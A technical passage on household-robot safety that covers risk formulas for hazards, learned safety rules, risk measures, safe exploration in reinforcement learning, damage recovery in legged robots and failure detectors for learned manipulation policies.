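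The limit of 0.1 is also hard to interpret. It would allow the robot to put a plastic bowl 2 centimetres from a hotplate, where Ertle's formula gives a risk of 0.086. Because the fire estimates above give a house fire a severity of 1, that risk amounts to an 8.6% chance of fire. The limit also applies to each field separately, so a robot carrying coffee through a crowd could cross ten fields with a risk of 0.09 each. The penalties would total 1.9, with 1 for the steps and 0.9 for the risks. This is less than the reward of 2 at the goal, so by these figures the trip is worthwhile.

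### Unidentified objects and dangers a few steps away

In an earlier simulation, the robot held an object that it could not identify with certainty. The object had a 90% probability of being a metal watering can, a 7% probability of being a plastic one and a 2% probability of being a petrol can. For the remaining 1%, Ertle had the robot assume a lethal object. If the risk is weighted by probability, this 1% alone adds 0.01, twice the 0.005 that Ertle reports for a plastic bowl near the stove.

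With a limit of 0.1, such a robot would refuse to handle anything it could not identify with at least about 90% confidence. This is a sensible way to deal with strange objects, although the robot might refuse many things in a cluttered home. But the rule works only if the robot's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. It would hardly help if the robot identified a petrol can as a watering can with 99% confidence.

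Ertle also wanted the robot to keep its distance from situations in which one wrong step would cause harm. The method imagines that the robot chooses its next steps at random, with every available action equally likely. If one of three actions leads to certain harm, the situation before it gets a risk of 33%. If one of three actions leads to that situation, the one before gets 33% of 33%, or about 11%. In general, if M contains the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one and r lists the risks of the situations, then

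risk after *n* random steps = Mⁿr.

In a simple computer game, a character had to reach an exit without falling into acid. The planner chose a longer route because one random step off the shorter route could have been fatal. The game had 23 possible situations with the scenery alone, and 816 with a moving monster and an emerald to collect. When the planner looked two steps ahead, the character could reach the exit without risk at a cost of 22. Collecting the emerald on the way raised the cost to 111 and the highest risk to 37.5%, so the detour made sense only if the emerald was worth at least 89.

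The percentages measure how close a danger is, not how likely the robot is to cause it, since a planner does not choose at random. They also depend on how many actions the designers provide. A situation in which the robot has one lethal action and two harmless ones gets a risk of 33%. Adding seven more harmless actions, such as turning its head or blinking a light, lowers the risk to 10%, although the danger is just as close. A single monster can multiply the number of situations, so a family of five in a kitchen would require many more shortcuts in the planning.

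### Learning safety rules from a demonstration

Writing a formula for every hazard takes a lot of work, so Ertle and colleagues tried having a computer learn some rules from human demonstrations. In these, a person can approach the danger without letting an accident happen and press a key whenever the situation becomes risky. Learning by trial and error was less suitable because the robot would have to cause accidents first, although Ertle also tested this method on a simulated cliff that changes shape.

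In one task, the demonstrator used an iron and pressed the key when it stood still on the board. In the other, the danger was a narrow object standing upright on another object, from which it could fall. A camera on the demonstrator's head tracked printed markers on the objects. For each moment, the computer received 14 numbers describing the objects' positions, angles and speeds relative to each other. It learned from three demonstrations of about two minutes each, and a fourth served as the test.

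Ertle favoured decision trees, which classify a situation by a series of simple comparisons. The tree for ironing was easy to follow. It classified the iron as safe if it was moving fast enough, standing upright, resting in its holder or above the board. The tree also contained a branch based on an angle that had no sensible meaning. An engineer could find and remove such a branch much more easily than a similar fault in a neural network.

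After three demonstrations, the tree for ironing recognised 85% of the risky moments in the test. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed dangers and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.80. With about 200 risky moments among 1,100, this corresponds to 30 misses and 55 false alarms. For stacking, the tree recognised only 61%, with an F1 score of 0.66. More demonstrations did not always help, as the F1 score for stacking had been 0.75 after two.

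Some of the misses may only reflect how quickly the demonstrator pressed the key. Even so, nobody should rely on a rule that misses 39% of risky moments to prevent a serious accident. Ertle similarly concludes that, for severe dangers, engineers should use such learning only while they design the robot, and check the results before it goes into service. Customers might teach a robot rules for minor dangers, but they may not realise what else the robot has learned. The demonstrations also have to approach a danger from every side.

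### Summing up risk in one number

Multiplying severity by probability can assign the same risk to a likely but less severe accident and an unlikely death. With coffee two fields from a person, an 80% probability of an accident with severity 0.1 gives a risk of 0.08, and so does an 8% probability of a death, which has severity 1. Many people would not consider these equally acceptable.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask which ways of reducing uncertain costs to one number are reasonable. They propose six axioms:

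- If one action never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Doubling all costs doubles the risk, and likewise for any other factor.
- The risk of two costs together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.
- If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add up exactly.
- Two actions with the same probabilities of the same costs have the same risk.

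Some common measures, such as the average cost plus the variance, fail this test. Suppose one route always costs 10 and another costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second route is never worse, but it scores 5 + 25 = 30 while the first scores 10, which violates the first axiom.

Another measure is the lowest cost that the robot has a 95% chance of not exceeding. If each of two errands has an independent 4% chance of an accident, this measure is zero for each. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one accident, so the measure for the pair is above zero, which violates the fourth axiom.

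The expected cost, which is what Ertle's robot uses, satisfies all six axioms. So does the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. The two can still lead to different decisions:

| Action | Expected cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of an accident with severity 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 8% chance of a death (severity 1) | 0.08 | 1 |
| Shortcut with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death | 0.001 | 0.02 |
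| Detour that always costs 0.01 in lost time | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the robot can take the shortcut or the detour, and the shortcut has the lower expected cost. The worst 5% of 1,000 trips by the shortcut are 50 trips, and one of them is fatal, so their average cost is 1/50 = 0.02. A robot that compares routes by the average cost of their worst 5% of trips takes the detour, because its average is lower.

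For rare harms, however, the second measure is less cautious than it seems. If an accident is the only harm counted and its probability is below 5%, the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes is 20 times the expected harm. If the shortcut is fatal once in 100,000 trips, that average is 0.0002 deaths per trip, and the robot takes the shortcut under either measure. If 10,000 robots each took it once a day, they would kill someone every ten days on average. To prevent this, designers need to set a risk limit for the whole fleet, or consider only the worst possible outcome and accept that the robot will refuse many useful tasks.

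### Risk structures and Bayesian networks

Later work, mostly on cars, has extended the method. A risk value helps a planner avoid a bad situation but not escape one. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, asks engineers to analyse the whole driving process, identify the hazards it creates and prepare automatic measures against those hazards or their consequences.

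Gleirscher's risk structures map hazards and the measures against them. Each hazard can be inactive, active or mitigated, and each state on the map is one combination of these conditions. The paths between states are events that activate a hazard and measures that bring it under control. Two hazards give up to 3² = 9 states, and ten give up to 59,049. For Ertle's robot, such a map would have shown an active hazard, the gun, with no measure against it. An engineer could then have added a command to put the gun down before the experiment began.

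Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that fixed safety measures force engineers to make very strict worst-case assumptions, which make autonomous systems too expensive to develop. Ertle's rule that every hotplate is hot is one such assumption. Reich and Trapp's SINADRA (2020), a framework for autonomous vehicles, instead uses Bayesian networks to estimate the risk of the particular situation. A Bayesian network represents how facts influence one another's probability, so a computer can use the facts it observes to infer others it cannot observe.

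A household robot could use the same idea to judge whether a hotplate is hot. Suppose that the plate is hot 10% of the time, and that the extractor hood runs 80% of the time when the plate is hot and 10% of the time when it is cold. If the robot hears the hood, the probability that the plate is hot is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

If the hood is off, the probability falls to about 2.4%, and the robot might use the stove as a shelf. But in a home where nobody ever turns the hood on, the hood being off gives no information about the stove, and the true probability is still 10%. The network makes the robot more useful as long as the household behaves like the households it models.

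In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler (2020) calls SINADRA a promising approach, but writes that it is still unclear how to certify that an autonomous system will always understand the situation well enough to manage all risks.

### Dangers that no rule covers

The main objection to this method is that its rules can never be complete. Ertle accepts this, but replies that rules about attributes also apply to objects that nobody had in mind when writing them. If a family buys a new plastic toy, the robot can keep the toy away from the stove without a new rule, as long as it can identify the material as plastic. Software updates can then add missing rules as robots report problems from people's homes.

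This reply is correct but incomplete. A list of particular objects would go out of date as soon as someone brought home something new, whereas the dangerous combinations of materials and energy change much more slowly. But a person or recognition software must still give each new object the right attributes. A camera may not be able to tell a plastic bowl from a ceramic one, and if the robot mistakes plastic for ceramic, it will not apply the rule about plastic.

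Even with the right attributes, the robot can miss a risk if no rule covers it. In the 2012 experiment, the cleaning solvent had the attributes "flammable liquid" and "toxic". The robot had a rule for flammable liquids near heat but none for toxic substances near people, so it could carry the solvent close past a person. The experiment used only seven objects and six rules, all chosen by the researchers themselves. A gap like this would be much harder to spot in a home, which contains hundreds of objects.

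The rules rate what happens when the robot brings one thing near another, so they cannot rate dangers that arise in other ways. Suppose a robot tidies away the walking frame beside an elderly woman's bed, and she falls when she gets up at night. The robot caused the danger by taking away something she needed, so no rule about plastic, heat or voltage would apply, however carefully the engineers had assigned the attributes.

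More recently, researchers have tried to get some of the missing rules from language models, which encode much common knowledge about everyday dangers. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke et al., 2025) uses a language model to infer which arrangements of objects are unsafe, such as a cup of water above a laptop. A safety filter then keeps the robot's arm away from them. This could save engineers from examining thousands of pairs by hand, and the model's answers might well include toxic solvent. But the robot still has to recognise the objects correctly, and someone has to check the model's answers.

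Ertle does not claim that a robot with safety rules will always be safer than one without. When it meets a new hazard, it may behave more safely, equally safely or less safely, depending on how well its rules fit the situation. For example, if a pan of burning oil is on the floor and the robot is carrying a fire blanket with a plastic handle, the rule about plastic and heat would keep the robot and the blanket away from the fire.

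## Learning again after the danger or the body has changed

Engineers' safety rules for a household robot will always have gaps, and a robot that learns might fill some of them itself. Two experiments tested how well this works. In one, a simulated robot had learned a path around a cliff, and then the cliff grew longer. In the other, a real six-legged robot lost a leg and had to find a new way to walk. Both robots could recover, but only by making mistakes first, and such mistakes would do far more harm in a living room.

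### Learning from rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a reward or penalty after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total. Common versions store a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, which estimates the total reward from then on. After each step, the program corrects this value by a fraction α of the error in its prediction:

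Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation it leads to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. Suppose a step has a value of −4 because the goal is four steps away and each step has a reward of −1. Then the step leads over a cliff, which gives a reward of −500 and ends the attempt. If α is 0.1, the new value is −4 + 0.1 × (−500 + 4), or about −54, and the program will probably go another way next time.

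A program that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one. It therefore has to explore by sometimes trying actions that do not look best. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action in a fixed share ε of all steps. This can reveal a shortcut, but it can also send the program over a cliff it has already learned to avoid. Suppose its route follows the edge for 20 steps, and at each step one of four directions leads over it. The program then falls on 93% of its trips if half of its steps are random, and on about 5% if 1% are random.

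### A cliff that grows without warning

In *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications*, Tokic, Ertle and colleagues (2012) turned a textbook exercise into a test of relearning, which Ertle later extended. The program has to cross a grid without stepping on a cliff cell. The penalty is 1 for each step and 500 for a fall. A fall ends the attempt, as does the 200th step.

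For the first 500 attempts there is one cliff cell, and the shortest safe route takes 4 steps. The cliff then grows, and for the next 1,500 attempts the shortest safe route takes 22 steps. It then grows again, leaving a gap one cell wide, and for the next 3,000 attempts the shortest safe route takes 42 steps. The program gets no signal that the cliff has changed. The change represents a danger that a robot cannot recognise as new, perhaps because a sensor has failed or because two situations look the same, like a hot ceramic plate and a cold one.

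The longer cliffs are much harder to avoid. On the longest, a program moving at random has only about a 7 in a trillion chance of reaching the goal. Ertle therefore divides a program's fall rate by the probability that a program moving at random would have fallen within the same number of steps. If a program falls on 10 of 100 attempts and one moving at random would have fallen on 50, the score is 0.2. A score near 1 is no better than moving at random.

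Ertle combined five exploration rules with two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, and ran each rule with its best and its worst setting.

| Exploration rule | How it explores | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | takes a random action in a fixed share of steps | relearned quickly | kept falling |
| Softmax | tries actions with higher values more often | relearned quickly | kept falling |
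| VDBE | explores more where results differ from predictions | relearned quickly | kept falling once the cliff had grown |
| VDBE-Softmax | like VDBE, but favours better actions when it explores | relearned quickly | largely relearned with Q-learning, kept falling at times with Sarsa |
| Reinforce VDBE-Softmax | adjusts its own setting | relearned slowly | has no setting to get wrong |

The best setting for ε-greedy was zero, which means no random actions. The program could still relearn, because each fall lowered the value of the step that caused it. But without random actions, it would keep taking the 42-step detour even if the cliff became shorter again.

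Ertle could find the best settings by repeating the experiment, but a designer has to choose a setting before anyone knows what the danger will be. The worst settings therefore better indicate what could happen in a home. The self-adjusting rule removes the need to choose, but on the longest cliff the learner still needed up to about 2,000 attempts to stop falling. A robot that crosses a stair landing ten times a day would take more than six months to make 2,000 crossings.

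Every combination fell several times before it learned the safe route. One reason is that these algorithms, in their basic form, keep a separate value for each cell and direction, so a fall at one point of the cliff teaches the program nothing about the next point. People generalise much better from a single scare. A robot with a neural network might too, but it would still have to fall once first.

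Ertle concludes that nobody should use these methods where safety is critical until this problem is solved. Many of the combinations did much better than random movement, so the methods may still help a robot that has no other strategy, for example because its prepared fallback turned out to be wrong.

The robot would also need a signal that something bad has happened. Ertle suggests treating a press of the emergency button as a large penalty. That could work if the robot drives into someone's shins. But if a plastic bowl starts to melt ten minutes after the robot leaves the kitchen, the robot may be vacuuming the hall when someone presses the button, and it would then learn to avoid vacuuming.

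### Exploring with a way back

Industrial plants have the same problem, because a learning controller can wreck an expensive machine while it explores. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) propose a method and test it on a simple simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives the turbine more power but can also cause humming in the combustion chamber that damages the machine.

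In their terms, a step is fatal if its reward is below a set limit. A state is supercritical if no way of acting can rule out a fatal step later. A state is critical if a safe way of acting still exists but a wrong action could remove it. All other states are safe.

The turbine's state can be supercritical while everything still looks fine, as with the robot that brakes too late for the staircase. The humming grows whenever the fuel is above 50% of the maximum, and the controller can change the fuel by only 5% of the maximum per step. Even if the controller starts cutting the fuel at once, it needs nine steps to bring it from 95% down to 50%. By the simulation's formula, the humming grows almost eighteenfold in that time.

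The method needs a backup policy that leads from a critical state to a known safe area. In a factory, this could be the controller that ran the plant before. If there is none, the program can learn one from recorded operation by looking for the action with the highest worst-case reward:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min{r, max Q_min(s′, a′)}.

This formula keeps the lowest future reward, much as the reachability value in a safety filter does, instead of adding up rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also needs a safety function to estimate that lowest reward for an untried action, assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards. The program explores only actions that the function rates as safe. It works outwards from the starting state in levels, trying all the permitted actions on one level before moving to the next.

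In the simulation, the program explored most of the safe area without a fatal step. It explored less when it learned the backup policy from 324 steps taken by a teacher, because the safety function then rejected some actions too early. Control policies learned from the data still earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, where 1.166 is the best possible.

Ertle objects that the method relies on two assumptions that may not hold for a service robot. The first is that every dangerous state has a backup, but nobody can prepare one for an unknown danger. The second is that a robot always passes through a critical state before an accident, so it has time to turn back. The growing cliff violates the second assumption because a cell that was safe for 500 attempts becomes fatal on the next. The same thing happens at home when a parent takes down a stair gate that the robot has brushed against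 for a year.

Backup policies still have some use despite this objection. A robot can retreat to a place that was safe a minute ago without knowing what the danger is, and this can work whenever trouble builds up gradually. Smoke, a slipping wheel or a tipping load may give the robot enough warning to retreat, but it would get no warning from a missing stair gate.

Engineers can also limit what the robot may try. Ertle describes work by Perkins and Barto, who use knowledge of the system to design a set of actions that are all safe, so the program can learn freely among them. Similarly, the STRANDS robot learned by choosing among routes that an engineer had drawn. Such limits protect against bad experiments only as far as the engineer's knowledge is correct and complete.

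### A six-legged robot loses a leg

The outlook is better when the robot's own body changes, because designers can prepare for damage without listing every kind. Robots usually diagnose the damage and choose a prepared response, which fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has prepared a response for that damage. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes a robot that skips the diagnosis and tries other ways of walking until one works well enough.

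The robot has 18 motors and a depth camera that it uses to measure its own speed. Each gait is defined by 36 numbers with 21 possible values each, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits, too many for a robot with a broken leg to search. The team therefore used a simulation of the undamaged robot to prepare a much smaller selection.

The computer sorted gaits by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground. With five levels per leg, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types. The computer started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked one from its collection, changed a few of the numbers that define it and simulated the result. It kept each new gait that was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. It has to do this only once for each robot design.

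When the damaged robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed for five seconds and measures how far it gets. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well. After one trial, the predicted speed of a gait x is approximately

μ(x) = P(x) + w(x) × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait),

where P(x) is the speed of gait x in the simulation and w(x) is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger the more similar the two gaits are. Suppose the tested gait reached 0.32 metres per second in the simulation but only 0.04 on the damaged robot. A fairly similar gait with a weight of 0.5 and a simulated speed of 0.30 drops to 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.16. A very different gait keeps its prediction, so it moves up the ranking.

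After several trials, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines all the corrections into a prediction μ(x) for each gait x, with an uncertainty σ(x). The robot next tries the gait with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x), where the constant κ determines how strongly the robot favours gaits with uncertain predictions.

The robot stops searching when its fastest measured gait reaches 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. For example, if it has measured 0.22 metres per second and the best prediction is 0.24, it stops, because 90% of 0.24 is 0.216. It also stops after 20 trials, a limit it reached in only 2 of 240 runs.

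The team tested the robot 40 times in each of six conditions. The last column shows the speed of a classic hand-designed gait in which three legs always support the robot.

| Condition | Median speed after adapting (m/s) | Hand-designed gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
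| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Most runs took between 3 and 16 trials. With two legs missing, it still reached about half of its undamaged speed. The method also worked on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 different conditions with stuck or misaligned joints, the arm usually found a solution in under 30 seconds.

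This is strong evidence that a robot can cope with damage its designers did not specify, since no simulated gait involved a broken leg. The map helped because it held many different gaits, including some that hardly used the leg the robot later lost. Without the map, the same kind of search did not find a working gait.

The designers still had to decide in advance how to sort the gaits and what counts as success, and they assumed that at least one gait in the map would still work after the damage. The user also has to set how large a drop in speed starts the search, and a robot should not start searching because a dog is leaning against it and slowing it down. Cully and colleagues leave the automatic choice of this threshold to future research.

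### Trials that could break the robot

The algorithm scores a gait only by the distance covered. Some damage can make the robot flip over, and its camera can then give false readings of several metres in either direction. The team set such readings to zero, so a gait that throws the robot on its back scores no worse than one that leaves it standing still.

In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that trial and error is likely to damage a robot further. In simulation, they had the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that costs about 250,000 euros, learn to crawl with locked joints. They counted a trial as unsafe if the forces where the robot touched the ground exceeded a limit.

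Their version predicts both the speed of each movement and the probability that it respects the limit. It then chooses the movement with the highest product:

expected improvement × probability of being safe.

If one movement has a predicted gain of 0.10 metres per second but only a 30% chance of being safe, its score is 0.03. Another with half the predicted gain and a 90% chance of being safe scores 0.045, so the robot tries that one.

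With the original algorithm, about 29 of 30 trials were unsafe in the median run. The new version reduced this to fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth, and the robot also found faster safe movements. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) reports that the robot could crawl safely again. This describes the final movement more accurately than the search, since nearly half of the trials for the fourth kind of damage broke the limit.

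The limit also protects only the robot. A designer could add a limit on the distance to the nearest person or the force of a kick by including one more factor in the formula. But the robot learns these probabilities partly from trials that break the limit, which is much harder to accept when the limit protects a person.

Researchers are still developing the trial-and-error approach. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) presents a benchmark for soft robots that adapt to damage without a prepared repertoire of movements.

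### Controllers that adapt while walking

Many newer walking robots adapt without separate trials. Engineers train a neural network in simulation while randomly varying the robot's mass, motor strength and other properties. The network learns to infer from recent movements what kind of body it is controlling. The network's weights stay fixed once the robot is in use, so it adapts only through its memory of the last fraction of a second or several seconds.

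In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. They locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. It tipped forward at first, but shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked again after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then began to move by swinging its thighs widely. Training had included neither case, although it had included large variations in how far the joints could move.

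The network can also learn from falls, because its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. On two legs without ankle motors, the robot fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. It still had to fall to learn, but it needed far fewer attempts than the thousands on the simulated cliff.

Other controllers estimate the change explicitly. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested this approach on the Go2, a 15.7-kilogram robot dog. A separate network estimates the range of each joint and the weight of the body from the last 0.4 seconds of movement and passes these estimates to the walking controller. The robot kept walking with a fully locked leg or a load of 5 kilograms, about a third of its weight. Without the estimates, the controller failed. An engineer can read such estimates in a log, which is harder when a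 network adapts implicitly. But the method covers only these two kinds of change, and the team had trained the robot for both in simulation.

Heavier robots have less room for error because they cannot recover their balance with quick, small steps as a small robot can. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026), a 68-kilogram robot kept walking after a knee motor suddenly lost power. The controller can change the rhythm of the robot's steps as well as the position of its joints. In simulation the robot also walked on stairs and ramps, but the test on the real robot took place on flat ground. The team leaves getting up after a fall to future work.

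| | Change | Time to adapt | Part of the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | damaged or missing legs | median of 66 seconds | no |
| Liu and colleagues | locked knee | 2 to 3 seconds | no |
| Liu and colleagues | lower legs cut off | 7 to 8 seconds | no |
| Li and colleagues | locked leg or 5 kg load | identified within 0.4 seconds | yes |
| Gravina and colleagues | knee motor without power | not reported | yes |

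Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *HORIZON* that training a robot on increasingly extreme variations makes it more robust only while it can still recover from its mistakes. If the simulated conditions are too hard from the start, the robot falls over at once and learns almost nothing. Their training program therefore makes conditions harder in small steps and returns to the last good version when a step fails.

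They then deliberately tested the controller in simulation under conditions beyond the realistic range. When only one group of properties changed, such as weight or motor strength, it succeeded in 68% to 95% of tests. When all seven groups changed at once, it succeeded in 36.8%, the best result of the five methods they compared. Real robots can also face several changes at once, as when a robot with a worn motor carries a heavy bag across a wet floor.

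A robot with a fixed network is easier to test than one that retrains itself every night. The fixed network remains the same program, so a manufacturer can pool the operating hours of a whole fleet. Clearing the robot's memory also returns it to its tested starting state. But its behavior still depends on its recent history, so engineers have to test it with many different histories.

### When the robot adapts beside a child

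These methods restore the robot's ability to move, and their tests measure speed, distance or time until a fall, but not danger to people nearby. A failed trial in a laboratory wastes a few seconds and perhaps scratches the robot's leg, but in a home the robot may fall on a child sitting on the floor next to it. A 68-kilogram robot releases about 200 joules if its body drops 30 centimetres, more than four times as much as the robot dog.

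Trials would also be common in a large fleet. If each of 10,000 home robots damaged a leg once a year and needed eight trials to recover, the fleet would try about 220 unfamiliar movements a day in people's homes. A safety filter could block some of the dangerous ones, but its calculations may be based on brakes and joints that work as they did before the damage.

For many service robots, it is better to stop and let someone repair them, as long as they stand securely without power. Trial and error makes more sense where no one can reach the robot or where staying put is dangerous. For example, a robot that breaks down on a pedestrian crossing should probably limp to the pavement.

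Controllers that adapt within a second avoid most of the trials, but they can adapt to the wrong thing. Li and colleagues' network estimates how far a joint can move, but not why it has stopped moving. A knee may stop bending because a gear has broken or because a child's hand is caught in it. The movement data could look much the same in both cases, so the robot would keep walking on its other three legs and drag the child along. To prevent this, a designer could have the robot stop and check the joint with a camera before it compensates, though this uses up the time that fast adaptation saves.

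## Failure alarms for learned manipulation skills

The damaged six-legged robot searched for a new gait because its speed had dropped. A robot arm that clears a table has no such simple warning sign, since it can move at its usual speed with nothing in its gripper. Engineers therefore build failure alarms, programs that monitor a learned policy while it runs and signal when it is failing or about to fail. These alarms differ mainly in whether they monitor the planned movements, the camera images or the numbers inside the policy's neural network.

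### How small errors grow

Many manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person performs a task many times, often by steering the robot, and a neural network learns to output the person's movement in each situation. The network never copies these movements exactly. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of every demonstrated path, the network has no example to follow from there, so its next movement is likely to be worse and take the gripper still farther from the demonstrations. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) names these compounding errors as one reason why learned policies fail outside their training conditions.

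Leaving the demonstrated situations is most damaging in long tasks. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving them at each step and cannot find its way back. On average, it spends about 19 steps outside them in a 200-step run and about 71 in a 400-step run, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps outside. If the policy could recover at once, the average for 200 steps would be 0.2.

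The network also outputs a movement for every image, and the movement doesn't show when the image is unlike those it was trained on. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a simulated robot that fails to grasp a bowl and then carries its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl should go. Demonstrations seldom teach a policy to try again because, as Astribot noted, experts rarely fumble.

Vision-language-action models are often given tasks they were not trained on. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones.

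### Do successive plans agree?

One obvious alarm is out-of-distribution detection, which signals when the robot's observations differ from its training data. *EqC* (2026) separates detecting failure from detecting novelty, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen and drop a cup in a familiar one. In one simulation by Agia and colleagues, two mobile robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how familiar the scene was sounded the alarm in every run, including the successful ones.

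Agia and colleagues' own system, Sentinel, monitors the robot's planned movements instead. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. The old and new plans overlap in time, so a program can compare the movements planned for the same moments. If these keep changing, the policy is probably behaving erratically.

Since two good plans can differ, Sentinel draws a whole batch of possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one. Its score is the sum of these distances so far:

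score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ.

Adding them up also catches a slight jitter that lasts for the whole run.

A policy can also act consistently but wrongly, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests designed to produce mostly such failures, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also shows a video of the run to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. Given a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, the model judges whether the robot is failing. Together the two checks caught 93% of the failures in those tests, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

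The team also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair. The consistency check caught 8 of 10 failures and the vision-language model caught 9. Together they caught all 10, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. This is a good result, but with only ten failures tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

### Learning only from success

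People can record successful runs fairly easily, but they can't record every way a robot might fail. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues therefore built FAIL-Detect, which needs only successful runs (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025). A separate network learns what the robot's camera images and joint positions look like during those runs.

Xu and colleagues compared several scores, and the most consistent one works as follows. The network f learns to turn observations O from successful demonstrations into random noise that follows a bell curve. A familiar observation turns into ordinary noise, while a strange one usually turns into a vector Z that is unusually long. The score is its squared length:

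Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖².

The team tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and on a pair of real robot arms that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. In some runs, they raised a simulated camera 10 centimetres partway through, crumpled the towel beforehand or replaced it with a green one.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the alarm catches 76% of failures and goes off in 24% of successful runs, or that it catches 95% and goes off in 43%. Both reported figures average the results of whichever score worked best in each test, so an engineer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy. With the best scores, the alarm came, on average,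 before a successful run would have finished.

### Reading the policy's internal features

SAFE, a failure detector by Gu and colleagues, uses the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action model, just before the model turns them into a movement. In several simulations, these numbers looked different in failed and successful runs, even across tasks. A small network trained on successes and failures in some tasks can therefore monitor others for failure. In one version, the network gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values, which takes less than a millisecond per step.

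Gu and colleagues measured how well the score separates failed from successful runs using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing. On tasks the detector had not trained on, ROC-AUC was 78% in simulation but only 64% on a real arm, compared with 87% on the real arm's training tasks. The real tasks were more varied, from unfolding a cloth to pressing a button, and their failures may have had less in common.

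Such tests can easily make a detector look better than it is. The simulator stops a successful run as soon as the task is done but lets a failed one continue until time runs out, so the length of a run would be enough to separate them perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing all runs of a task at the same elapsed time.

For one simulated policy, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after only one step. The policy may already have been in difficulty, or the detector may have learned which tasks tend to go wrong. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) criticises SAFE's training for labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal beginning, and argues that this makes alarms come too early or too late.

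| | Sentinel | FAIL-Detect | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it watches | planned movements and video | camera images and joint positions, in its best version | internal features of the policy |
| Recordings it needs | successful runs | successful runs | successful and failed runs |
| Real tasks | pushing a chair | folding a towel, wiping up a spill | 13 short tasks such as closing a drawer |
| Result on the real robot | 10 of 10 failures, 1 false alarm in 10 | balanced accuracy about 74% | ROC-AUC 64% on new tasks |

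The results in the last row use different measures and tasks, so they do not show which system is best.

### Setting the threshold

The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction, which Mootz and colleagues used to calibrate a safety filter, can set this threshold from successful runs, whatever the distribution of their scores. Each run contributes one score, such as its highest, because a false alarm at any step interrupts the robot. *CheckVLA* (2026) warns against using the per-step false-alarm rate instead. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one.

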